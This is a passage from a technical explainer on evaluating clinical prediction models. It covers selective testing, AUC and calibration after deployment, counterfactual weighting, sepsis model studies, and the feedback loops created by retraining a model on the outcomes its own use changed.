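A model that learned the second row perfectly would put patients with normal ECGs first. That order is wrong among untested patients, the ones a triage model would need to sort. The model's AUC among them was 0.38, so it ranked the healthy patient above the ill one in 62% of pairs. The ranking reversed only when enough cases were hidden and testing was selective enough. With 70% of cases hidden, the AUC dropped below 0.5 only once testing was more than about 60% of the way from random to fully selective. With fully selective testing, it dropped below 0.5 once 35% to 40% of cases were hidden.

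#### When correction fails

The researchers then tried to repair the simulated model by weighting the tested patients to resemble the untested ones.

| How they trained the model | AUC among untested patients | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| On all disease, with no correction | 0.378 | 0.325 |
| On all disease, weighted by the ECG alone | 0.378 | 0.325 |
| On all disease, weighted by everything that affected testing | 0.638 | 0.183 |
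| On visible disease only, with no weighting | 0.638 | 0.214 |

Weighting by the ECG alone did not help, because the bias came from what doctors knew besides the ECG. Weighting by each patient's true chance of being tested worked, but a real hospital would seldom know it. Training on visible disease restored the ranking without requiring knowledge of why doctors ordered tests. However, the model's probabilities were less accurate because they left out the hidden cases, and the method requires labels that separate one form of the disease from another.

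#### Evidence from patients

To test the idea on real patients, the researchers used data from an American emergency department. They further trained three large models, already trained on many ECGs, on catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. Only 2,437 visits included catheterisation, while 65,854 included neither catheterisation nor a stress test. On the catheterised patients, the models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. For the untested patients, the team used major heart events within 30 days as a substitute label, and the AUCs fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, worse than chance. The AUCs for deaths alone were also below 0.5.

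In a second experiment, they trained models on ECGs from 13,589 patients in Chongqing, all of whom had had their heart arteries imaged. Each model learned to recognise a different form of the disease. They then applied the models to the American patients.

| What the model learned to recognise | AUC for heart events, tested patients | AUC for heart events, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blockage of an artery | 0.633 | 0.709 |
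| Heart attack with the classic ECG pattern | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that pattern | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.402 | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.573 | 0.517 |

Among untested patients, the tenth with the highest scores for complete blockage had a 30.5% rate of heart events, and the tenth with the lowest had 2.7%. The unstable angina model showed the reverse, with a rate of 5.7% in the highest-scoring tenth and 34.3% in the lowest. The model for any acute coronary syndrome gave high scores to both kinds of patient, so it was close to useless. About 70% of the acute coronary syndrome in its training data was unstable angina, which matches the proportion of hidden cases in the simulation.

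The unstable angina result is probably weaker evidence than it looks. In the Chongqing training data, about 23% of the recordings labelled as not unstable angina came from people having heart attacks. A model trained on those labels would learn that signs of a heart attack make unstable angina less likely, regardless of which patients doctors had chosen to test. This would explain why its AUC was already below 0.5 among tested patients. The model for any acute coronary syndrome does not have this problem, because its labels count heart attacks as disease, but its AUC for the same outcome fell only from 0.573 among tested patients to 0.517 among untested patients.

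The results for the American models are open to a different doubt, because the outcome changed along with the patients. A model that predicts who will get a stent may be bad at predicting who will die, even if selective testing plays no part. Some patients may have gone without catheterisation because they were too frail for it, and then died of something else. Schubert and colleagues accept that heart events are an imperfect stand-in for missed disease. The simulation proves that the reversal can happen, and the patient data are consistent with it, but neither shows how much of the drop in accuracy it caused.

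Developers of an ECG model should still train it on conditions that an ECG can show, or give it the symptoms and blood results that doctors use. They should also check it on patients doctors did not choose to test. The researchers expect the same problem in breast screening, where some cancers show clearly on a mammogram and doctors find others only through further imaging or an examination.

### Testing a random few

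A hospital can avoid most of these assumptions by testing a random sample of the patients it would normally send home. If it tested 400 of the 4,000 untested patients with chest pain, it would expect to find about 25 blockages, or 6.25%. Applied to all 4,000, that rate gives 250 missed blockages and an overall rate of 10%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Without the random tests, the overall rate could be anywhere from 5% to 85%.

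Random testing works because who gets a label depends on chance rather than a doctor's impression, so unrecorded reasons for testing cannot bias the result. It is easiest to justify for a cheap and safe test such as a blood test. Few hospitals would catheterise patients at random, so for coronary disease they might have to combine the results of random blood tests with records of later cardiac events.

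The hospital would need to repeat the random testing after introducing its model. Of the 4,500 patients who then go untested, 350 have a blockage, so testing 400 of them at random would reveal about 31 blockages. Adding the estimated 350 missed cases to the 150 that doctors found gives a rate of 10% again, although the recorded rate has fallen to 3%.

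## Scoring a model that is already in use

Even a hospital that records every outcome can misjudge its model, because the usual scores compare predictions with outcomes that the model has influenced.

The invented department's model gives only two scores, high for patients with the warning sign and low for everyone else, so its AUC is easy to work out. Take one patient who deteriorated and one who did not. The model orders the pair correctly if only the patient who deteriorated has the sign, and wrongly if only the other one does. Otherwise it gives both the same score, which counts as half. This simplifies to

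AUC = ½ + ½ × (share of deteriorating patients with the sign − share of other patients with the sign)

Before the launch, 600 of the 1,000 deteriorating patients had the sign (60%), as did 1,400 of the 9,000 others (15.6%). The AUC was therefore 0.72. With the model in use, 100 of the 580 deteriorating patients have the sign (17.2%), as do 1,900 of the 9,420 others (20.2%), and the AUC is 0.49.

| | Before the launch | Model in use |
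|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations | 1,000 | 580 |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| High-scoring patients who deteriorate | 30% | 5% |
| Deteriorating patients who had a high score | 60% | 17% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.080 | 0.067 |

The model's AUC has fallen to slightly below chance. Its Brier score has improved, although its prediction for patients with the sign is now wrong by 25 percentage points. The model gives these patients a 30% risk, so each patient who deteriorates adds a squared error of 0.7² = 0.49, and each who stays well adds 0.3² = 0.09. Preventing deteriorations therefore lowers the average error, even though it makes the predicted risk less accurate for the group.

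Mishler and Dalmasso, who are concerned with fairness between groups, show that error rates and predictive values generally shift when a model changes who gets treated, even if the patients stay the same. Suppose 1,000 patients with the sign come from each of two neighbourhoods, and staff fast-track all of those from the first but only half of those from the second. In the first neighbourhood, 5% deteriorate. In the second, the fast-tracked patients have a 5% risk and the rest have a 36% risk, so 20.5% deteriorate. An auditor who checked how often a high score was followed by a deterioration would conclude that the model works better for the second neighbourhood, where patients got worse care.

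### A harmful model with a rising AUC

A model can also do harm while its AUC improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It uses a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so the centre reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, who are likely to live long enough to make the side effects worthwhile. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has stopped treating the patients who benefited and now treats only patients who do not.

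Suppose 1,000 patients have slow tumours and 1,000 have fast ones. Six-month survival for patients with slow tumours is 60% with or without treatment. For those with fast tumours, it is 40% with treatment and 20% without.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow tumours | 600 | 600 |
| Survivors with fast tumours | 400 | 200 |
| AUC for predicting survival | 0.60 | 0.71 |

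At first, 600 of the 1,000 survivors (60%) and 400 of the 1,000 patients who died (40%) had slow tumours, so the AUC was ½ + ½ × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.60. Under the new policy, 200 more patients died, but the AUC rose to 0.71 because 600 of the 800 survivors (75%) and 400 of the 1,200 patients who died (33%) had slow tumours. If the centre had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients with slow tumours, it would have spared 1,000 people the side effects without reducing survival, and the AUC would have stayed at 0.60.

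In their numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC held steady or rose, sometimes by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects. A high AUC before launch doesn't rule this out, because the result doesn't depend on how well the model did on the old records. Doctors already use a similar policy in small-cell lung cancer, where some prognostic scores are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. If the treatment would have helped those patients, an AUC measured afterwards could look excellent.

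### Reading a change in AUC

Van Amsterdam and colleagues set out when a change in AUC means harm and when it means benefit. Their table, slightly rearranged, is:

| What the model predicts, and who gets treated | Care before the launch | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome; treat patients likely to do well | Everyone treated | Harm | Benefit |
| A good outcome; treat patients likely to do well | Nobody treated | Benefit | Harm |
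| A bad outcome; treat patients at high risk | Everyone treated | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome; treat patients at high risk | Nobody treated | Harm | Benefit |

The reasoning relies on there being only two kinds of patient. If the hospital used to treat everyone or nobody, the launch changes care for just one kind, so any change in the AUC must come from that group's outcomes. The AUC rises if the gap between the groups widens and falls if it narrows. At the cancer centre, only the patients with fast tumours lost treatment. They already had the worse outlook, and the gap widened, so their outcomes must have worsened.

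The invented department belongs in the last row of the table because it had no fast track before the model, it gave priority to high-risk patients, and its AUC fell. The table correctly lists this as a benefit.

The AUC can also fall when a model harms patients. Suppose a second hospital has the same 10,000 patients but begins with enough staff to treat all of them as quickly as a fast track would, so only 167 deteriorate. To save money, it adopts the model and keeps quick care for only the 2,000 patients with the sign. Now 580 deteriorate, and the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.49. The two hospitals have identical records after the launch and about the same fall in AUC, but the model prevented 420 deteriorations in the first and caused 413 in the second. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC always falls when a treatment helps everyone and a hospital reserves it for patients at high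 risk. In triage, the AUC can therefore be expected to fall whether a hospital uses the model to extend quick care or to ration it.

Besides assuming two kinds of patient, the table is valid only if the hospital previously treated everyone or nobody, the new policy treats one group and not the other, and the mix of patients stays the same. Everything else that affects outcomes must also stay the same, so drift can produce a false reading. The paper leaves to future work both scores with many levels and hospitals that already treated some patients and not others. The table therefore doesn't cover most emergency departments, where nurses already set priorities.

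The table can also be wrong because patients share a queue. Suppose the hypothetical fast track moved patients to a bed sooner but not to a doctor, so that it left their risk unchanged and raised everyone else's from 5% to 6%. Deteriorations would rise from 1,000 to 1,080. The AUC would fall from 0.72 to 0.70 because the two groups' risks would be closer together, and the table would wrongly indicate a benefit.

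Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to work out afterwards whether a model did harm if a hospital launched it without a proper evaluation. They don't recommend it for judging new models, for which they prefer a trial that randomises which caregivers can see the predictions.

### Calibrated before and after

Calibration after launch is even easier to misread. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the old records and is still calibrated once its predictions decide who gets treated, then for each kind of patient either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference to the outcome. This is because a calibrated prediction equals the outcome rate for that kind of patient, so if the same prediction is calibrated under both the old and the new care, the two rates must be equal.

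In the invented department, the model predicted that 30% of patients with the sign would deteriorate, and 5% now do. If a manager required the prediction to stay accurate, the model could meet that requirement only if the fast track failed to prevent deterioration.

The result is exact only in the simple setting of the proof. With many predictors, different kinds of patient share a score of 30%, and calibration depends only on their average outcome. If the fast track helped half of them and harmed the other half equally, the model would stay calibrated. Drift could also hide a real benefit, for instance if sicker patients began to arrive as the model started to prevent deteriorations. A hospital with few patients may be unable to tell whether calibration has changed.

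Poor calibration after launch does not show that a model has succeeded either. The cancer model predicted that 40% of patients with fast tumours would survive, but 20% did. The direction of the error is more informative than its size. A helpful model would lead to fewer bad outcomes than predicted and a harmful one to more, but drift can cause an error in either direction.

### Weighting the patients who waited

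Analysts can score predictions against what would have happened if every patient had waited, rather than against what did happen. The hospital observes the outcome of waiting only for patients who did wait, and they are not typical. Inverse probability weighting corrects for this by counting each of them more than once. If one in ten patients of a certain kind waited, each one who waited counts ten times.

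*Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* gives the method for any measure that averages a penalty over patients. Let Lᵢ be the penalty for patient i's prediction, such as the squared error, let e(Xᵢ) be the probability that a patient with characteristics Xᵢ waits, and let n be the number of all patients, including those on the fast track. Then

estimated average penalty if everyone waited = (1/n) × the sum, over patients who waited, of Lᵢ ÷ e(Xᵢ)

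The estimate approaches the right answer as the amount of data grows if exchangeability, positivity and consistency hold and the probabilities are correct. The prediction model doesn't have to be good, so a hospital can use the method to score a bad one.

Suppose the invented department picks 200 of its 2,000 patients with the sign by lot and makes them wait. It gives their fast-track places to 200 of the 8,000 patients without the sign, also picked by lot. As a result, about 52 more patients deteriorate overall. Of the 200 patients with the sign who wait, 72 deteriorate. Each had a one in ten chance of waiting, so each counts as ten patients, and the weighted rate is 720 out of 2,000, or 36%. Of the 7,800 patients without the sign who wait, 468 deteriorate. Each counts as 8,000 ÷ 7,800, or about 1.03 patients, so the weighted rate is 480 out of 8,000, or 6%.

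The AUC weights each pair of patients by the product of their individual weights. The weighted records contain 1,200 patients who deteriorated, 720 of them with the sign (60%), and 8,800 who did not, 1,280 of them with the sign (14.5%). The AUC is ½ + ½ × (0.600 − 0.145) = 0.73.

| Which outcomes the analyst uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| All patients, as recorded | 0.53 |
| Only patients who waited, without weights | 0.56 |
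| Only patients who waited, with weights | 0.73 |

The middle row shows why dropping the fast-tracked patients isn't enough. Only 200 of the 8,000 patients who waited have the sign, so the patients the model is best at finding are nearly absent. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) compares this shortcut with weighting in simulations where the true performance is known. It also uses weighting to check predictions of survival with and without a liver transplant.

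Weighting also gives a more useful check of calibration. The model predicted 30% and 5%, and the weighted rates are 36% and 6%. It ranks patients as well as it ever did but understates the risk of waiting by a sixth, because it was trained on records from a time when nobody was overtaken. The department can correct this by multiplying every prediction by 1.2. An analyst who used the unweighted records would instead cut the prediction for patients with the sign from 30% to about 8%.

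The choice of score can decide which of two models a hospital keeps. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* describes a simulation in which about half the people received a treatment that lowered their outcome. The researchers fitted the same type of model twice, once ignoring treatment and once weighting the untreated people to represent everyone.

| | Error on recorded outcomes | Weighted estimate of error without treatment | True error without treatment |
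|---|---|---|---|
| Model that ignored treatment | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Model for the untreated outcome | 5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

An analyst who used the recorded outcomes would have kept the model that was worse at predicting what happens without treatment.

### A second chance to be right

In the lottery, the hospital knows each patient's chance of waiting because it set that chance itself. With ordinary records, analysts have to estimate it, and a poor estimate spoils the weights. A doubly robust estimator adds a second model, ĥ(Xᵢ), which predicts the penalty for each patient if that patient waits:

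estimated average penalty = (1/n) × [the sum, over all patients, of ĥ(Xᵢ) + the sum, over patients who waited, of (Lᵢ − ĥ(Xᵢ)) ÷ e(Xᵢ)]

The analyst starts with a guess for every patient, then uses the patients who waited to measure how far off the guesses were. The estimate approaches the right answer if either the guesses or the estimated chances of waiting are right.

The same formula works for the deterioration rate, with the outcome in place of the penalty. Suppose the analyst guesses that 20% of the 2,000 patients with the sign would deteriorate if they waited. That guess implies 40 deteriorations among the 200 who did wait, but 72 occurred. With the correct weight of ten, the 32 extra cases become 320, or 16% of 2,000, and the estimate is 20% + 16% = 36%. If the analyst instead guessed 36% but wrongly believed that one in five had waited, there would be no extra cases, and the estimate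 would still be 36% despite the wrong weight.

| | Correct chance of waiting (10%) | Wrong chance of waiting (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guess (36%) | 36% | 36% |
| Wrong guess (20%) | 36% | 28% |

Another simulation in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* shows the same pattern for the AUC. The model's true AUC in an untreated population was 0.784, but the estimate from the recorded outcomes was 0.742. When the researchers deliberately used the wrong type of model to predict who got treated, weighting gave an estimate of 0.762 and the doubly robust method gave 0.782. Weighting also tended to give the least precise estimates.

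The paper then applies the methods to 4,149 American adults eligible for statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. It tests how well two models predicted ten-year cardiovascular risk without statins. One model ignored that some people later started taking them, and the other corrected for it. On recorded outcomes, the model that ignored statins had a slightly lower squared error, 0.069 against 0.072. All three corrected methods reversed the order, but they gave different errors for the model that ignored statins (0.086, 0.090 and 0.109). The researchers take this as a sign that at least one of their supporting models was wrong. The paper also describes the corrected AUCs as lower than the uncorrected ones, but its own figures show them as higher, so the AUC results need some caution.

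### When weighting fails

If staff always follow the score, no patient with the sign waits. Their chance of waiting is then zero, so the weight, which is one divided by that chance, is undefined, and there are no patients to apply it to. A doubly robust estimator doesn't solve this, because no data would support its predictions for these patients. An analyst could still evaluate the model on patients without the sign, but in the invented department they all have the same score, so the AUC would be 0.5 whatever their outcomes.

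Unrecorded reasons cause a failure that is harder to notice, because the calculation runs normally and gives no warning. In the case where nurses let 200 patients with the sign wait because they looked well, weighting would leave the estimated risk of waiting at 15% instead of 36%. Even if the 6% for everyone else were correct, the AUC would come out at 0.60 instead of 0.73. The doubly robust version would give the same wrong answer, because its guesses would come from the same 200 patients.

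Very large weights make the estimate unstable. With 200 patients randomly assigned to wait, the 36% estimate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. With 20, each patient counts as 100 and the margin is about 21 points, so one additional deterioration would raise the estimate by 5 points. Analysts often cap large weights, which makes the estimate more stable but brings back some of the bias.

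Repeated decisions make weights grow quickly. Suppose staff review waiting patients every hour and move half of them up each time. A patient still waiting after four reviews had a one in 16 chance of that, so they count as 16 patients. To handle treatment that starts later, the method in *Prediction under interventions* ignores a patient's record from the moment the patient departs from the plan and weights those who remain. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* warns that after many decisions, too few people may have followed the plan for simple weighting to work.

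### Predicting performance at another hospital

A hospital that is thinking of buying a model wants to know how it will perform on its own patients. Ulichney and Coston deal with selective labels and a change of hospital together, by multiplying two weights. One is the weight for having a label. The other is how common a patient's characteristics are at the new hospital compared with the old one. In simplified form, with n as the number of patients at the old hospital:

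estimated error at the new hospital = (1/n) × the sum, over labelled patients at the old hospital, of Lᵢ × (how common Xᵢ is at the new hospital ÷ how common it is at the old one) ÷ (chance of having a label)

Their full method adds a model of the error as a correction, much as the doubly robust estimator does.

The formula also works for triage if "waited" replaces "has a label". Suppose 40% of patients at a second hospital have the warning sign, compared with 20% in the invented department. Each patient with the sign who was chosen by lot to wait then counts as 10 × 2 = 20 patients. The model's Brier score for the risk of waiting would rise from 0.09 to 0.13, only because the second hospital has more patients whose outcomes are hard to predict. This assumes that waiting is equally dangerous at both hospitals, but it would probably be more dangerous at the second, where patients who wait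 would have twice as many urgent patients ahead of them.

The researchers' intensive care experiments used simulated outcomes at three hospitals whose patients differed in age and ethnicity from the original hospital's. A method that corrected only for missing labels was about right when the patients were similar to the original ones but biased when they were not. A method that corrected only for the change of patients became more biased as testing became more selective. At one of the three hospitals, the results were too uncertain to show which method had the smallest overall error.

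Ulichney and Coston then used real laboratory results, such as raised troponin and low blood oxygen, which existed only for patients whose doctors had ordered the test. For some conditions and hospitals, the unadjusted error estimate and the estimate corrected only for missing labels were both much lower than theirs. The true error is unknown, so the comparison shows that the choice of method matters but not which method was right.

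The experiments in which the researchers deliberately broke each assumption may be the most useful to a hospital. Their method coped reasonably well when some kinds of patient almost never had a label, and when the two hospitals' patients differed greatly. Every method became more biased as an unrecorded factor had a stronger effect on both testing and outcomes. Bias also increased when similar patients had different risks at the two hospitals. A successful launch creates such a difference in risk, because it changes the outcomes of the patients whom the model ranks highly. The estimate is therefore best read as a forecast of the model's performance before staff begin to act on it.

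### Scoring only what came before treatment

Models that update their scores during a hospital stay have a different weakness. A doctor's order for antibiotics can raise the score, so the model appears to predict what the doctor already suspects. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which used antibiotics as one of its inputs. They studied 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the highest score up to a chosen moment.

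| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays that involved sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition, so a score that came before that point was often still too late to alert the doctor.

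Some of the decline had other causes. Less information is available early in a stay, and a simple comparison model that used no orders also declined, from 0.60 to 0.51. Taking the highest score may have added to the decline. Patients with sepsis typically met the definition about 5 hours after arrival, while patients without it typically stayed 86 hours. A longer stay gives a score more opportunities to reach a high value by chance, which could push the AUC below 0.5 even for a model with some predictive ability.

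Restricting the scores in this way removes the doctor's influence on the prediction but does not correct for masked outcomes. The invented department's model already scores everyone at the door, before any treatment, and its AUC still falls to 0.49.

The figure of 0.47 is now mainly of historical interest, because Epic released a second version in 2022 that does much better on the same kind of test. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for scores before sepsis began, and between 0.80 and 0.90 for scores before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Staff at those systems could see the model's alerts, which could have affected the labels. But the scores that Dutta and colleagues studied were hidden from staff and also did well, except before the first lactate order, so this effect probably does not explain most of the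 improvement.

These averages leave out some of the patients who matter most for triage. The second version is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These excluded patients made up between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the health system, and many of them must have been ill when they arrived.

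The AUC also depends on whether each patient or each score counts once. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined the second version over 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when they counted every score separately. The separate scores are closer to what a nurse sees, since nobody knows during a stay whether the current score will be the highest.

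A warning can come before a patient meets the research definition of sepsis and still be too late to help. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the patient met that definition. The correct warnings in Wong and colleagues' study typically came 1.9 to 10.3 hours before that point, and at two of the four health systems the typical lead was less than 5 hours. Eight cases are too few to set a standard, and doctors treating real patients don't have a prepared summary to read. But if the clinicians' answers are roughly right, many warnings that counted as early would have come after treatment should have started.

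## What happens when the model is retrained on its own results

Most developers would want to replace the invented department's model after seeing an AUC of 0.49. They would ordinarily do so by naive retraining, which means fitting a new model to data gathered while the old one was in use, as if the old one had had no effect. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, compare this to mistakenly concluding that nobody needs the influenza vaccine. A high risk of influenza persuades people to get vaccinated, influenza becomes rare, and a new risk assessment then makes the vaccine seem unnecessary. The problem can arise whenever a health service replaces a score that doctors already act on, such as Scotland's score for emergency admissions.

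### The cycle in the invented department

While the first model was in use, 5% of patients with the warning sign deteriorated, compared with 6% of those without it. A model fitted to these records therefore gives higher scores to patients without the sign. The usual check before launch would not reveal the mistake, because the new model does slightly better than the old one on the newest records, with an AUC of 0.51 compared with 0.49.

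The department now has 2,000 fast-track places for 8,000 patients with the same high score. Suppose it gives the places to the first 2,000 who arrive. Their risk falls to 0.8%, and 17 of them deteriorate. The other 6,000 patients without the sign wait, and 360 (6%) deteriorate. All 2,000 patients with the sign also wait, and 720 (36%) deteriorate. The total is about 1,097, compared with 580 under the old model and 1,000 with no model.

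The next retraining uses these new records, in which the sign looks extremely dangerous, so patients with the sign go back to the front. Deteriorations fall to 580, the sign looks harmless again, and the cycle repeats.

| Round | Who gets the fast track | Deteriorate with the sign | Deteriorate without the sign | All deteriorations | Whom the retrained model ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
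| 0 | Nobody | 30% | 5% | 1,000 | With the sign |
| 1 | With the sign | 5% | 6% | 580 | Without the sign |
| 2 | Without the sign | 36% | 4.7% | 1,097 | With the sign |
| 3 | With the sign | 5% | 6% | 580 | Without the sign |

Over a full cycle the department averages 838 deteriorations a round, which is fewer than with no model but 258 more than if the developers had kept using the first model without retraining it. They would also have trouble noticing their error. The model's AUC of 0.24 in round 2 looks like severe drift, and retraining appears to fix it because deteriorations then fall by almost half.

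The cycle depends on how well the fast track works. If it divided a patient's risk by three instead of six, 10% of patients with the sign would still deteriorate in round 1, and the retrained model would keep ranking them first. In this department the order reverses only if the fast track divides risk by more than five. A real model has many predictors, though, and even with a weaker treatment it could rank a treated group below another group whose true risk is lower.

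### Pooling old and new records

Developers can train on all their records instead of only the newest. Pooling rounds 0 and 1 gives 700 deteriorations among 4,000 patients with the sign (17.5%) and 880 among 16,000 without it (5.5%). The model correctly ranks patients with the sign as higher risk, so the department avoids the bad round. But its 17.5% estimate for them is about half the 36% risk they would face if they waited, so a department that uses thresholds could put them in too slow a queue.

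Each further round with the model in use dilutes the original records. The pooled risk for patients with the sign falls to 13.3% after the next round, and after 26 rounds it drops just below the risk for everyone else. One bad round follows, which raises it back above the others' risk for about another 31 rounds. This hardly matters to a hospital that retrains once a year, but one that retrained every month would reach the first bad round in a little over two years.

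Hospitals also have a good reason to discard old records, because drift makes them less relevant. If the invented department kept only its latest three rounds of records, those from before the model would drop out after round 3, and the order would reverse immediately.

Liley and colleagues listed the effect of pooling as an open problem. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) answer part of it in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*. They prove that using data from earlier rounds makes retraining settle in a broader class of problems, and in their experiments it also settled faster. However, the simplest case shows that a model can settle on the wrong risk.

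### Scores that settle and scores that swing

Take a group of similar patients, half of whom deteriorate without treatment and a tenth of whom deteriorate with it. Suppose staff treat a share of the group equal to the model's score r, so that a score of 30% leads them to treat 30% of these patients. The next model learns the resulting average:

next score = 0.5 × (1 − r) + 0.1 × r = 0.5 − 0.4r

The first model, trained before anyone acted on a score, gives 0.5. Later models give 0.3, 0.38, 0.348 and 0.361, and the scores settle near 0.357. At that point staff treat 35.7% of the group and 35.7% deteriorate, so retraining no longer changes the score. This figure is the average risk under the mix of care that the score brings about, and it lies between the treated risk (10%) and the untreated risk (50%). A nurse who read it as the untreated risk would underestimate that risk by 14 percentage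 points.

Liley and colleagues study the general form of this process. They write ρₑ for the score that a given kind of patient gets from the model trained in round e, and show that

ρₑ₊₁ = h(ρₑ)

where h is a decreasing function. It decreases because a higher score leads staff to intervene more, which lowers the risk that the next model learns. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) uses the term "self-negating" for predictions that push outcomes away from themselves.

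To isolate this effect, Liley and colleagues assume nearly ideal conditions. Each round has new patients with the same mix of characteristics, staff always respond to scores in the same way, and developers estimate the risks in the latest records perfectly. These assumptions rule out drift and a shortage of data as explanations for what goes wrong.

Because h decreases, there is exactly one score z₀ for which h(z₀) = z₀, and retraining leaves that score unchanged. Their theorem concerns whether other scores reach it:

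- If the slope of h stays between −1 and 0 by some margin wherever the scores go, the scores converge to z₀. In the example the slope is −0.4, so an error of 14 points becomes 6 points on the other side, then 2 points on the first side, and so on.
- If the slope at z₀ is steeper than −1, the scores do not converge unless they start exactly at z₀. They end up alternating between two values.

With repeated retraining, the scores either settle at one value or end up alternating between two. Each score is a decreasing function of the previous one, and applying a decreasing function twice gives an increasing one. Every second score therefore moves steadily in one direction, and these scores must approach a limit because a probability cannot pass 0 or 1.

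The researchers give a formula for a patient whose risk is extremely sensitive to small changes in condition. Only the patient's previous score changes between rounds. The formula gives successive scores of 50%, 4%, 43% and 6%, and the swings gradually narrow until the scores alternate between about 33% and 9%.

The theorem does not strictly cover the invented department, where the fast track is all or nothing and one group's score affects the other group's wait. But the department alternates for a similar reason, because when one group's score passes the other's, even by a tiny amount, 2,000 fast-track places move from one group to the other.

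Naive retraining can also make developers reject a better method. In a simulation by Liley and colleagues, a crude first model gave patients one of only two possible scores, and its predictions differed from the true risks by 0.124 on average. A logistic regression trained on the same kind of data had an error of 0.056 when nobody acted on any score. Its error rose to 0.197 when staff had acted on the crude model's scores before the regression was trained. A hospital that compared 0.124 with 0.197 would blame the new method, but the likely cause was that acting on the crude scores had created a sudden jump in risk that a smooth formula could not fit.

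Liley and colleagues suggest keeping the old score and adding the new one after it. Staff act on the old score, then act again on the new one, which estimates the risk that remains. In a simplified case, this can bring all patients towards the same level of risk, but it can also make the scores behave chaotically. The method would be hard to use in triage, where staff would have to act on every old model in turn, and it does not limit the total cost.

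### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar theorem for models with any number of settings. They call the process repeated risk minimization:

θₜ₊₁ = the settings θ with the lowest average loss ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θₜ)

Each new model is the best fit to the data that the previous model brought about. Whether the sequence converges depends on three constants.

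| Constant | What it limits | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ε (sensitivity) | How far the data can move when the model's settings move by one unit | 0.4 |
| β (smoothness) | How much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the settings change by one unit | 2 |
| γ (strong convexity) | How gently the loss can curve: a larger γ means that the data favour one model more clearly over its neighbours | 2 |

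They measure how far the data moves by the "earth mover's distance", the least total shifting needed to turn one distribution into another. The last column applies to the score 0.5 − 0.4r with squared error as the loss.

Under the theorem, retraining converges to a single model if εβ/γ is below 1. If two models' settings are one unit apart, the data they bring about differ by at most ε. That difference changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Since the loss curves by at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most εβ/γ. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. In the example this factor is 0.4, so five rounds reduce a gap to about 1% of its original size. With a factor of 0.9, the same reduction could take 44 rounds, and with a factor above 1 the gap may grow.

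Perdomo and colleagues also show that if any one of these conditions is dropped, retraining never converges in some cases. The theorem also assumes that the department responds to every model as if it were the first one deployed (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). This assumption would fail if nurses had learned from the last model to watch for a particular sign.

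### A stable model and a best one

A model is stable if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces. Retraining a stable model gives the same model back. A model is best, or "performatively optimal", if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the data its own use produces. Kehrenberg and colleagues stress that neither property implies the other. Stability is much easier to check, because a developer can retrain the model once and see whether it changes. To check that a model is best, the developer would need to know what would happen if each alternative model were used.

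Both definitions concern prediction error, which is different again from patients' health. In the example with the score 0.5 − 0.4r, three different scores come out on top:

| Score | Why someone might choose it | Share treated | Share who deteriorate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35.7% | Stable | 35.7% | 35.7% | 0.230 |
| 38.9% | Lowest prediction error | 38.9% | 34.4% | 0.228 |
| 100% | Fewest deteriorations | 100% | 10% | 0.900 |

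The score with the lowest error is slightly too high. It leads staff to treat more people, which makes deterioration rarer and so easier to predict. The score that helps patients most leads staff to treat everybody, but it is wrong for nine patients out of ten. The hospital needs a model because it does not have the resources to treat everybody.

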